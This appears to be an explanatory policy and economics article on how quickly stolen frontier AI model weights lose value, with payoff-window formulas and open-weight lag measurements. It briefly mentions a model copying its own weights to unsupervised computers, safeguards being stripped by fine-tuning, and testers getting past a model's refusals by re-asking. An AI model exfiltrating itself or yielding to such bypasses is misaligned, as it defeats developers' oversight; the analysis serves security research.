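# How fast a stolen frontier AI model loses its value

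## What a thief gains from stolen model weights

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers called weights. A developer can spend hundreds of millions of dollars producing them. Someone who copies the file and has suitable computers can run the model without paying for that work. The most attractive targets are frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability reached at a given date. How long a stolen model stays valuable to the thief depends on how quickly other people release cheaper and better ones.

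Direct evidence of how fast a stolen model loses its value is scarce. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research survey that over 100 experts helped to produce, states that no confirmed public case of weight theft was known as of December 2025. The available evidence therefore comes mostly from the prices, release dates and test scores of models that people obtained lawfully.

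### How weights work and who can download them

Nearly all current general-purpose models are neural networks, programs that pass data through layers of simple connected units. A weight is a number that records the strength of one connection. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes on examples, so the weights come to hold what the model has learned. Pre-training, the stage that uses the most computation, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of material, for example to improve its answers to medical questions or teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer. One answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, though newer "reasoning" models need more because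 they write out long intermediate steps before they answer.

A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps private. Customers can use it through a chat application or through an API, which lets their own software send it requests. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API, but the fine-tuning runs on machines the developer controls, and the weights stay there. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Most open-weight models are not fully open source, because their developers keep the training code and data private. Releasing weights is permanent, since a hosting site can take the file down but can't delete the copies people have already made.

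### Why anyone would steal them

Dave Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that he describes as hastily written, gives a list of seven items that makes a good starting point. Two of them are really reasons why a theft would disappoint: he doubts that a thief could make money by selling public access to the model, and he doubts that weights alone would teach a rival laboratory much about how to build the next one. The other five are motives proper. A thief could

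- strip out the safeguards and use the model for mass surveillance, weapons development or terrorism;
- sell the weights to another government;
- get hold of a model that its developer has not yet released;
- publish the weights out of a belief that AI should be open to all.

The remaining possibility is that the "thief" is the model itself, copying its own weights to computers where nobody supervises it. That is a different kind of safety problem, and knowing the copy's market value does little to explain it.

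Banerjee does not rank the motives or give evidence for them, but they differ in how time affects what the thief gains. An activist who wants to make a model freely available achieves little if an equally good one already is. A government that wants an unreleased model gains most in the months before its release. Someone planning a single attack may need the model to work for only a few weeks.

### What a holder of weights can do that a customer cannot

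Customers' requests to a closed model pass through the developer's computers, which gives the developer most of its control. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a set of tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists what a developer can no longer do once weights are public: watch for misuse, ban a user, improve the safeguards when someone finds a weakness in them, or withdraw the model. A developer whose weights are stolen loses the same powers over the thief's copy.

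A thief who has the weights can run the model in private, without the external filters that screen requests. Safeguards inside the weights, such as a trained habit of refusing to help with weapons, last a little longer. But Sella Nevo, who led work on weight security at the research organisation RAND, said in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that a holder can remove those by fine-tuning. Sometimes fine-tuning is unnecessary. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusal by asking again a few times.

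The thief can also retrain the model for a purpose its developer would never have approved, on data the thief would never have sent to a foreign company. The stolen copy stays the same even when the developer changes or retires the model, so the thief can build a system around it without having to adapt to those changes.

An open-weight model offers all of these freedoms at no charge. Its users can run it privately, remove its safeguards and retrain it, and nobody can take it back. Lawful users value these freedoms too. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a commission of the US Congress, Lohn (2026) observed that major American companies use Chinese open-weight models because they can run them on their own servers instead of sending sensitive data to OpenAI, Anthropic or Alphabet. Freedom from the developer is therefore a reason to steal a closed model only when it does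 the thief's job better than the best open-weight model.

### What does not come with the file

A thief needs chips to run stolen weights. In an earlier report on securing weights, RAND (2024) named only two things a thief would still need to abuse a model: computing power for inference and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. The architecture is small, hard to keep secret, and can be partly inferred from the weights. RAND estimated that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process). That estimate is old and applies to old models, but for a thief with modest needs, answering questions still costs far less than training.

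A thief with large ambitions needs data centres as well as the weights, whether to serve millions of customers or to set thousands of copies to work on research. For this reason, Banerjee thinks that a state such as Russia could not undercut OpenAI on price, even while selling OpenAI's own model. He allows for an exception if the stolen model is unreleased and offers better performance for the money than anything on sale, but he expects that the developer would respond by releasing its best model and winning on scale. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built the same constraint into a scenario in which China steals both finished weights and secret training methods from American laboratories but still trails by three to six months through 2028 because it lacks enough computing power. Since the scenario assumes this constraint, it cannot confirm that compute would be the bottleneck.

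A thief who steals the weights also usually doesn't get the methods and data behind the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), finds that weights give a thief capability that can be used without further research, while a stolen training method gives the capacity to build model after model. The method may be worth more in the long run, but only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, so weights are useful to a wider range of thieves.

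Weights do reveal some of the techniques used to make them, and Banerjee points out that a model trained on its developer's internal documents might disclose trade secrets to anyone who questioned it skilfully. He adds that an intruder good enough to take the weights has probably taken many of the secrets too. But that would be a larger theft, and its value would change differently over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some methods give an advantage for only weeks, while others may stay valuable for years.

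Finally, the thief gets neither the developer's later improvements to the model nor the software around it, such as web search, tools and connections to fresh information. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with this kind of software. A capable thief can rebuild some of the software and fine-tune the copy further, but would have to break in again to get the developer's next model. Banerjee suspects that laboratories would tighten their security after a first theft, but he is unsure how much this would help, since "security is hard".

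### What the model cost, what it earns and what it adds

Discussions of weight theft often confuse three different sums of money. One is what the model cost to make. For 2023's leading models, RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the cost of a leading model has since risen to hundreds of millions. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo reasoned from such figures that a thief avoids spending hundreds of millions of dollars. This is true for a thief who would otherwise have trained an equivalent model, but very few would have. A criminal gang that was never going to train one saves nothing. Training cost also can't show how a model's value changes over time, because it stays the same even when nobody wants the model any more.

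The research group Epoch AI's informed guess is that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a gross margin of about 30 per cent, meaning that about 30 cents of each dollar of revenue remained after paying for the computing power to serve customers. OpenAI still had to cover research and development from that. Those earnings depend on OpenAI's customers, products and data centres. A thief who copies the weights gets none of these, and OpenAI goes on serving its customers as before.

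A thief gains from a stolen model only to the extent that it serves the thief's purpose better than the next-best alternative. That alternative might be the thief's own model, an open-weight model, or paid access to a closed one. It might also be distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it picks up some of the same abilities. Someone who can get most of a model's abilities this way has less reason to steal its weights. Lohn notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet have all accused Chinese developers of distilling American models.

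Banerjee's argument about resale rests on this third sum. He supposes that another government might pay $100 million or more for frontier weights, but doubts they would be worth it. If open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier, the buyer gains only a couple of months' lead. His other two reasons are that selling public access to the model would be unprofitable and that the weights alone would teach little about building the next one. These are the first two items on his list, and they apply to a buyer as much as to a thief. He also assumes that only countries competing to build the most advanced AI would buy, which strengthens his case more than he acknowledges, because those countries are the most likely to have good models already. The weights would also keep losing value while the two sides negotiated.

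The argument is sound if the gap is only a couple of months, but Lohn told the commission in April 2026 that Chinese models had tended to run about half a year behind the American leaders. The value of a lead also depends on how it is used. Six months' advantage is worth next to nothing for drafting advertising copy, but it could be worth a great deal for finding flaws in other countries' software before anyone repairs them.

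Lohn thinks that until recently China had limited reason to steal American AI, and that its own developers were competing with free models that were good enough for many uses. He thinks its motives are growing because the leading models have begun to offer a tactical advantage, especially in hacking, and because Anthropic had withheld Mythos, one of the strongest, from general use. Nobody outside could try Mythos, so a government that wanted to know what it could do would have to steal it. Withholding a model makes stealing it more valuable because outsiders cannot pay for access instead.

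Three changes reduce a stolen model's value to the thief over time. Falling prices reduce what the thief saves by owning a model instead of paying for access to one of similar quality. Newer models give paying customers better capabilities than the stolen one has. And once open-weight models catch up, the thief's model is no better than one anyone can download. On one set of short hacking tasks, for example, AISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's closed Opus 4.6, released that February. Together, these changes determine the payoff window, the period in which a stolen model is in use and still beats the thief's next-best alternative.

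How quickly stolen weights lose their value depends on what the thief wants to do with them. Rodriguez asked Nevo whether their value is limited because a better generation of models will soon arrive. Nevo thought this was relevant for countries competing over economic progress, though a theft might still put the attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. He thought it hardly mattered to someone who wants to use a model to "do something terrible" that the developer had a more capable one a few months later. The stolen model can still be used for that purpose. A newer model protected by the developer's safeguards would not meet that person's needs, so the theft becomes unnecessary only when a model with the same dangerous ability is available without those safeguards.

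## How to calculate the payoff window

Comparing the stolen model with the thief's next-best alternative month by month, and adding up the differences, gives the value of the theft:

V = Σ [S(t) − A(t) − C(t)] / (1 + r)^t, summed over the months from t = d to t = T

where

- V is the value of the theft on the day it happens, before subtracting the cost of the break-in;
- t is the number of months since the theft;
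- d is the start-up delay, the months that pass before the stolen model does any productive work;
- S(t) is what the stolen model's work in month t is worth to the thief;
- A(t) is what the next-best alternative would be worth in the same month, after the thief has paid for it;
- C(t) is the cost of running the stolen model that month, including chips, electricity and staff;
- r is the monthly discount rate, which makes later benefits count for less than immediate ones;
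- T is the month in which S(t) − A(t) − C(t) falls to zero and the stolen model stops being worth running.

All amounts are in money. For a thief with no commercial aim, S(t) is the most it would pay for the model's work in month t. S(t) includes benefits from that month's work that arrive later. For example, Banerjee imagines a thief taking an unreleased model that makes AI research five times faster. Research done in month three counts toward S(3) even if its benefits arrive a year later.

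Economists value patents in much the same way. In many countries, patent owners must pay a yearly fee to keep a patent in force. Pakes and Schankerman (1984), in *The Rate of Obsolescence of Patents, Research Gestation Lags*, valued a patent as the discounted sum of each year's revenue minus that year's fee, and assumed that the owner stops paying once the revenue no longer covers the fee. Their formula has no separate term for an alternative because a patent's revenue already reflects the competition. Many thieves earn no revenue from a model, so the formula for a theft needs A(t) as a separate term.

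Running costs can end the window early. Whelan, in *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity* (2002), modelled firms that scrap working computers once they cost more to support than they bring in. Whelan cites a consultancy's estimate that in 1998 firms spent $2.30 on IT staff and consultants for every dollar they spent on hardware. Similarly, a stolen frontier model may need many more chips to run than a slightly weaker open-weight model, so a thief who pays for the chips may switch to the weaker model before it has fully caught up.

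*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a more extreme case, in which developers stop increasing the computation they use for training and use a hundred times more when the model answers questions. Running a stolen model of this kind on the scale of today's leading services would cost far more than training it did. The paper concludes that the weights would be worth only the training cost they save, which it says falls about fourfold each year. Few thieves would save that cost, but all of them would have to pay to run the model. The running costs cancel out if the alternative is an open-weight model that needs just as much computation, but not if it is paid access, since a large developer can usually run a model more cheaply than a thief can.

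Discounting matters much less over such short periods. At 10 per cent a year, a benefit six months away is worth about 5 per cent less than the same benefit today. A thief who expects to be caught should use a higher rate, but the calculations below leave discounting out.

### Why the three forces do not add up

A thief doing a particular job needs only one alternative to the stolen model, so A(t) is the value of the best one available. Falling prices, newer closed models and open-weight competition all raise A(t), but an improvement in an option other than the best has no effect until that option becomes the best. Giving each of the three its own depreciation rate and adding the rates together therefore overstates the loss.

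Suppose a stolen model is worth $100,000 a month to a thief after running costs. Paid access to a closed model would be worth $50,000 a month and an open-weight model $60,000, so the thief gains $40,000 a month over the better alternative. Six months later, price cuts and a better closed model have raised the value of paid access to $75,000, and a new open-weight release has raised the value of that option to $80,000. The thief's gain has fallen by $20,000 a month, to $20,000. Adding the two improvements together would overstate the loss as $45,000 a month, which is more than the original gain.

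The forces also overlap. The price of a given level of ability often falls because a developer has released a newer model that does the old one's work for less. Counting the price cut and the successor separately would then count one event twice. Whelan warns of the same mistake in computer statistics. Official figures for computer investment already count a better machine as a larger quantity of computer. Ordinary depreciation rates for computers are high largely because better machines keep appearing, so applying those rates to the adjusted figures counts the improvement twice.

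Cheaper computation reduces C(t), which can help the thief. But it usually makes the alternatives cheaper too, so only the difference between the two savings affects the value of the theft.

### How long the window lasts

For a thief who needs a private copy without safeguards, the relevant alternative is usually an open-weight model. Let h be the head start, the number of months between the theft and the stolen model's public release. Let L be the lag, the number of months between that release and the arrival of an equally good open-weight model. The open-weight model then arrives h + L months after the theft. The thief has been using the stolen model only since month d, so the payoff window W is

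W = L + h − d

With a six-month lag and two months of setup, a thief who steals the model on release day has a window of four months. Stealing it three months before release extends the window to seven months. If the theft happens three months after release, h is −3 and the window is one month. A negative W means there is no window.

The lag L in this formula has to start at public release. If it started when the developer finished the model internally, adding h would count the months before release twice. L is also a forecast of how long open-weight models will take to reach the stolen model's level. Researchers can measure how long open-weight models took to match earlier frontier models, but that time is a good estimate of L only if the pace of catching up stays the same.

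The formula overstates the window for a thief who would be content to pay for access. That thief can buy the same ability on release day, so the advantage in ability lasts only h − d months. After that, the theft saves money only if running the copy costs less than paying for access.

### Steady and sudden loss

Two thieves with payoff windows of the same length can lose very different amounts of value from the same delay, depending on how the alternative catches up to the stolen model.

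Under steady loss, the alternative improves by an equal amount every month. The stolen model's monthly advantage therefore shrinks in a straight line and reaches zero when the window closes. If the advantage shrinks by k each month, then it is k × W when the thief starts work. On a graph, the total value is the area of a triangle with base W and height k × W:

V = ½ × k × W²

Under sudden loss, the alternative stays where it is until one release brings it level. The stolen model gives the same monthly advantage, b, throughout the window and none afterwards. The total value is now the area of a rectangle:

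V = b × W

With a six-month lag and no head start, a thief who can begin at once has six months. A two-month delay reduces that to four. The thief then keeps (4/6)², or 44 per cent, of the value it would have had without the delay if the loss is steady, and 4/6, or 67 per cent, if the loss is sudden. The delay removes a larger share of the value under steady loss because the earliest months are the most valuable.

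| Start-up delay (months) | Window left (months) | Value left, steady loss | Value left, sudden loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 5 | 69% | 83% |
| 2 | 4 | 44% | 67% |
| 3 | 3 | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 11% | 33% |

Stealing the model three months before release, with the same two-month delay, lengthens the window from four months to seven. That multiplies the value by 1.75 under sudden loss and by about three under steady loss. An error in the forecast lag also matters more under steady loss, because the value is more sensitive to the length of the window.

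Economists have names for both patterns. Diewert (2005), in *Issues in the Measurement of Capital Services, Depreciation, Asset Price Changes*, calls an asset that works perfectly until it suddenly becomes useless a "one-hoss shay" (after a carriage in a comic poem) or a lightbulb. The steady pattern is called "linear efficiency decline". Diewert's equations count in whole periods, so in the worked case they give 48 per cent for steady loss instead of 44. Both methods give 67 per cent for sudden loss.

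The resale price of a stolen model can fall even while its usefulness stays the same. Whelan gives the example of a lightbulb that lasts exactly ten years. It shines as brightly in its ninth year as in its first, but loses roughly a tenth of its original value each year because less time remains. Someone who buys a stolen model four months into a six-month window, and can use it immediately, gets a third of the original value if the loss is sudden and a ninth if it is steady. News can lower the price faster. Diewert shows that if an invention due in the next period will make an existing asset worthless, the asset loses its whole value in one step. An announcement that an equally good open-weight model is coming next month would have much the same effect on the price of stolen weights.

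A stolen model probably loses its value for any one job suddenly, when an open-weight model good enough for that job comes out. For a thief with many jobs, the value might fall more steadily, because each new release can do a few more of them.

### Uses that need a fixed level and uses that need an edge

The calculations so far assume that the stolen model's work is worth the same every month. This is true of some uses but badly wrong for others. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) helps explain the difference. As chips and training methods improve, reaching a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can afford it. Pilz, Heim and Brown call this the access effect. For example, training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys better performance,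 which they call the performance effect. The biggest spenders can therefore stay ahead while everyone else reaches levels that once only the biggest spenders could reach.

A fixed-level use needs a certain level of ability and gains little from more. Pilz and colleagues mention programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s and have had little room to become more useful since. A thief might want a model to sort intercepted messages by topic, or to complete one particular attack. Better models elsewhere do not make the stolen one worse at these jobs. It keeps its value until the access effect brings the same ability to a model the thief can use freely, and then loses it suddenly.

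For fixed-level uses, L should be the time open-weight models will take to reach the level the job requires, which may be well below the stolen model's level. If that takes two months, the thief has at most two months from release, however good the stolen model is.

A relative use benefits the thief only if they do better than someone else. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of financial trading, lawsuits and competition for an audience, where a small advantage can bring most of the reward. These uses lose value through the performance effect. When rivals get a better model, the stolen model's work becomes less valuable, so S(t) falls even if the thief's alternatives have not changed.

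A trading firm that steals a model three months before release and needs two months to set it up has one month in which no competitor can get the model. From release day, competitors can rent the same model, so the firm loses its lead. If the developer releases a successor four months later, competitors can rent that and move ahead. If open-weight models lag by six months, they match the stolen model two months after the successor's release. The formula L + h − d gives this firm a seven-month window, but the firm leads its competitors for only the first month and is behind them after the fifth. During the last two months the stolen model still beats any open-weight model, but that is worth little if the trader with the best model takes most of the profit.

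*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) presents a model of how fast a company that sells AI loses value when it stops improving. The rate is about 1 + θ(1 − 1/N) times the rate at which the frontier advances, where θ measures how readily customers switch between AI models and N describes the structure of the market. The paper sets θ at 2.5. If N is the number of equal competitors in the market and there are four, the multiplier is about 2.9, so a frontier that advances by 10 per cent a year costs the company nearly 30 per cent of its value. A company alone in the market would lose 10 per cent. The 30 per cent figure depends heavily on θ, and it applies to a thief who sells to customers, not to one who uses the model in private.

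Some uses change from one type to the other. For example, breaking into a particular computer system takes a fixed level of skill until its owner repairs the weakness. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their better models to find such weaknesses before people with weaker models exploit them. The attacker would then be racing the defenders' newer models. The researchers doubt that this would work as well in biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped design. A stolen model with that ability could stay dangerous long after its successors appeared.

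### What economists know about obsolescence

Research and development (R&D) produces knowledge, which doesn't wear out. Pakes and Schankerman argued that it nevertheless stops earning money for its owner, because other people learn it and newer inventions replace it. A stolen copy of a model's weights likewise works as well in its second year as on its first day, but it loses value as the alternatives improve.

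To estimate the speed of this loss, Pakes and Schankerman looked at how many patent owners in Britain, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland were still paying their renewal fees in the 1930s. Owners pay only while a patent earns more than its fee, so the rate at which they stop paying shows how fast revenues shrink. Pakes and Schankerman estimated that revenues shrank by about 25 per cent a year, with a plausible range of 18 to 36 per cent. Earlier researchers had assumed between 4 and 10 per cent, partly because they treated knowledge like machinery. A survey of about 35 firms supported the higher estimate. On average, the firms thought the products of their research were virtually obsolete after roughly nine years.

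Later estimates vary widely by industry. *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital* (Li and Hall, 2016) puts the annual loss at 11 per cent for pharmaceuticals, 31 per cent for software and 36 per cent for computers, compared with a traditional assumption of 15 per cent for all industries. The results can also depend heavily on the method. Li and Hall's estimate for the car industry was 73 per cent when they assumed that research earned a return of 8.9 per cent, but 12 per cent when they assumed 1 per cent. *Measuring the Returns to R&D* (Hall, 2005) applies two standard methods to the same American manufacturers and finds an annual loss near zero with one and 20 to 40 per cent with the other.

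*How High Are the Giants' Shoulders* (Caballero and Jaffe, 1993) comes closer to measuring the effect of successors. It uses data on 567 large American firms from 1965 to 1981 to estimate how much value a firm loses relative to its industry if it invents nothing while its competitors keep inventing. The average was about 4 per cent a year, but in drugs it was about 25 per cent. In Caballero and Jaffe's theory, value falls faster when new products substitute more easily for old ones and appear more often. AI models are easy to replace, since a customer can often switch by changing a few lines of software, and new ones appear often. Caballero and Jaffe also distinguish how fast a product loses market value from how fast the ideas behind it stop being useful to inventors. A rival developer could therefore still learn from a stolen model that nobody would choose to run.

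Even the fastest of these rates would be a poor guide to how quickly a stolen model loses value. At Li and Hall's rate for software, an asset keeps about 83 per cent of its value after six months, while the stolen model in the worked case above has none left by then. AI's rapid development explains part of the difference, but the economists' rates also describe a different kind of loss, a constant percentage decline that never reaches zero. Pakes and Schankerman found that this pattern fitted their data well, but the data averaged many patents that lost value in different ways. A single stolen model can lose all its value to a thief on the day an equally good one becomes free.

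Patents, secrecy and established customers also protect a company's research from competitors for a time, and Pakes and Schankerman thought that patents might slow the loss of value. The thief of a model has no such protection. The developer still owns the same model, can sell access to it, and is usually working on a better one.

Delay also matters more to a thief than to a company investing in research. Li and Hall cite a 2010 American survey in which companies waited an average of 1.94 years for research to start paying off. The wait was worthwhile because the benefits then lasted for years. For a thief with a six-month lag and no head start, a two-year wait would be four times as long as the whole window.

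Li and Hall point out that most R&D is never sold in an open market, so economists have to infer its value from companies' profits. That method doesn't work for stolen models because thieves don't publish accounts. Outsiders can observe only the alternatives to using a stolen model, through the prices of paid access and the release dates and test scores of other models.

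## Lags measured on public benchmarks

The payoff formula requires a value for L, the time open-weight models take to match a closed model after its release. Researchers estimate L from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for scoring models. If a closed model first scored 60 per cent on a benchmark in January and an open-weight model first did so in June, the lag on that benchmark is five months.

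A single benchmark can't track the gap for long. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models get almost everything right and their scores no longer distinguish them. A much harder benchmark can't distinguish older models, which all score close to zero. Researchers therefore combine many benchmarks into a composite index, a single capability score that can cover models from several years.

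### How a composite index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of it. The underlying method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles one that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* connects them with this equation:

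expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating two models of similar capability, but only if both are near its difficulty.

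A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from a large table of results. Most models have taken only some of the tests, but they can be compared through models that took several. Suppose model A scored 80 per cent on an old test and model B scored 50 per cent on a new one. If model C scored 80 per cent on the old test and 20 per cent on the new one, then A is probably about as good as C, and B is better than both.

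The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the research organisation METR when the index began. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time.

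A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, so a new open-weight model may be missing from the index for a while. A model's score can also change without retesting, because each new batch of results affects the calculation for every model.

### Matching dates

On a chart of index score against time, one line can show the best closed model released so far and another the best open-weight model. Each line steps up only when a better model comes out. The vertical distance between the lines is the gap in points, and the horizontal distance is the lag.

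An open-weight model's lag is the number of days from the earliest date on which a closed model had scored at least as high to the open-weight model's release. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates this lag for 23 open-weight models, each of which had beaten every earlier one. The lags ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months on an index published by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models.

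In October 2025, Epoch AI measured how long the best open-weight models took to match the best closed models, using every score that both had reached since January 2023. The lag averaged 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, though Epoch's headline gave it as three months. The gap in scores on the same date averaged 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The lag varied a lot between models. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while in the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

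Epoch AI repeated the measurement in May 2026 and found an average lag of four months and a gap of 8 points (interval 7 to 11), which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and measured the time since the last day on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The October average weighted every score equally, while the May average weighted every day equally, so the rise from three months to four is only weak evidence that open-weight models were falling further behind.

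Both studies also counted a statistical tie as catching up. In the May study, an open-weight model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of calculations, each made from a random resample of the benchmark results. This rule is generous because a model can pass it even if it is probably worse. When Epoch required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The six-month figure is more useful for judging a theft, because a thief whose model is probably better still has some advantage.

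On the same index, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. That comparison excludes American open-weight models such as Llama, which a thief could also have used.

### A worked case: Kimi K2.6

The Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.60 in Epoch's May 2026 table. The best closed models of summer and early autumn 2025 scored slightly lower. The first closed model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, with 153.45. Kimi K2.6 was therefore 153 days, or about five months, behind at release.

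Kimi K2.6's score is an estimate, however, with an interval from 148.44 to 159.28. If the true score were at the bottom of the interval, GPT-5 would have been the first closed model to reach it, on 7 August 2025, and the lag would be 256 days. If it were at the top, the open-weight model would have led all closed models for three days, until OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro reached the same score.

By September 2026, Epoch AI had recalculated the scores, and the intervals were much narrower. The table below repeats the matching with those scores and adds Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, which is dated 16 July 2026 in the September data.

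| Model and scores used | Kimi's score | First closed model to reach it | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, May | 151.60 (central) | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 days |
| | 148.44 (low) | GPT-5 | 256 days |
| | 159.28 (high) | None before Kimi K2.6 | Below zero |
| Kimi K2.6, September | 151.00 (central) | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 days |
| | 149.37 (low) | GPT-5 | 256 days |
| | 152.57 (high) | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 days |
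| Kimi K3, September | 157.33 (central) | GPT-5.4 Pro | 133 days |
| | 154.74 (low) | GPT-5.2 Pro | 217 days |
| | 159.70 (high) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 84 days |

The range for Kimi K2.6, which ran from more than eight months behind to slightly ahead, narrows to between five and eight months behind. Small differences in score can still change the lag substantially. Raising Kimi K2.6's score by about two points has no effect, but lowering it by slightly less than two points adds more than three months to the lag, because the score then falls below GPT-5's and Kimi K2.6 is matched to an earlier model.

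This exercise probably makes the May figures look less certain than they were. GPT-5 has an interval of 146.38 to 157.62 in the same table, even though the scale fixes its score at 150. Much of the uncertainty therefore seems to affect the whole scale, so it would move Kimi and its rivals up or down together. Epoch allowed for this by comparing models within each resample, but the table above doesn't use that method.

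### Why eight points can mean four months or seven

Epoch's September analysis also found that the best score has risen in a nearly straight line by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At that rate, a gap of 8 points represents almost seven months, but date matching gave four months for the same gap.

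The tie rule explains about two of the three missing months, since dropping it raises the matched lag to six months. Much of the rest probably arises because the frontier advances in jumps. When GPT-5.5 Pro came out, it was 7.75 points ahead of Kimi K2.6 on the May scores, which is 6.6 months of progress at the trend rate. But only 5.1 months had passed since Gemini 3 Pro first took the frontier beyond Kimi's level. Gemini 3 Pro exceeded that level by 1.85 points on the day it came out. The vertical gap includes those points, which amount to about a month and a half of progress at the trend rate, but the date matching counts them as taking no time.

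Date matching pairs Kimi K2.6 with Gemini 3 Pro because Gemini 3 Pro was the first to pass the level Kimi K2.6 later reached, even though Gemini 3 Pro's full score was higher. The overshoot matters to a thief because someone who stole Gemini 3 Pro on its release day would have kept an advantage until an open-weight model reached that full score. On the September figures, that took until Kimi K3, 240 days after Gemini 3 Pro's release.

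The same calculation is possible for every closed model that set a record. Epoch's September data list 13 of them from September 2024 to June 2026, and open-weight models had matched ten by the time of the analysis. On central scores, catching up took between 116 and 286 days and averaged a little over 200, or nearly seven months. This average is closer to the L in the payoff formula than Epoch's headline figure of four months is. It may still be too low, because it leaves out the three records that no open-weight model had matched. One of these, set by GPT-5.4 Pro, had already stood for 180 days.

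### Lag at release and lag today

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides more recent measurements. It uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale, because the firm's main index changes its benchmarks between versions. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September 2026. Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days. By 3 December it was 93 days.

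The lag grew even though Kimi had not become any worse, because it is measured from the date the closed frontier first reached the best open-weight model's level. Until a better open-weight model appears, that date stays the same and the lag grows by one day every day. A better release then cuts it suddenly. An average over many days, like Epoch's from May, will therefore be higher than the lags on release days alone.

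Lag at release is the better guide to when a payoff window closes. If Kimi K3.1 Pro was on a par with Claude Fable 5.1, as Raschka judged, a thief who took Fable 5.1 on the day it came out had 64 days before anyone could download an equivalent. A two-month start-up delay would have left only about three of those days. The 93-day figure measures how old the best free capability is, so it doesn't extend the window past day 64.

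The lag also depends on which release date is used. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that Moonshot unveiled the model on 23 October and promised the weights for 4 November. Counting from the unveiling would cut the lag to 52 days. The later date is the right one for a thief who needs a private copy, because nobody outside Moonshot could run the model on their own machines until then.

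Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, 175 days after Claude Fable 5 had reached the same level in June. A stolen copy of Fable 5 would have kept its advantage for that long only if the thief was unwilling to use a Chinese model, because China's Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed Fable 5 on 4 November, after 148 days.

All these counts start at a closed model's public release, but Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The head start h in the payoff formula covers that earlier period. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release.

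### Other ways to measure the lag

Mozilla, which makes Firefox and advocates open-source AI, measured the lag with METR's time horizons instead of a composite index. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), its report, puts the lag at about 4.4 months. Closed models' time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, so 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, and closed models could handle tasks 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as long as open-weight models could. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction. It also found that open-weight models' horizons were doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If so, the lag would depend on the date of measurement.

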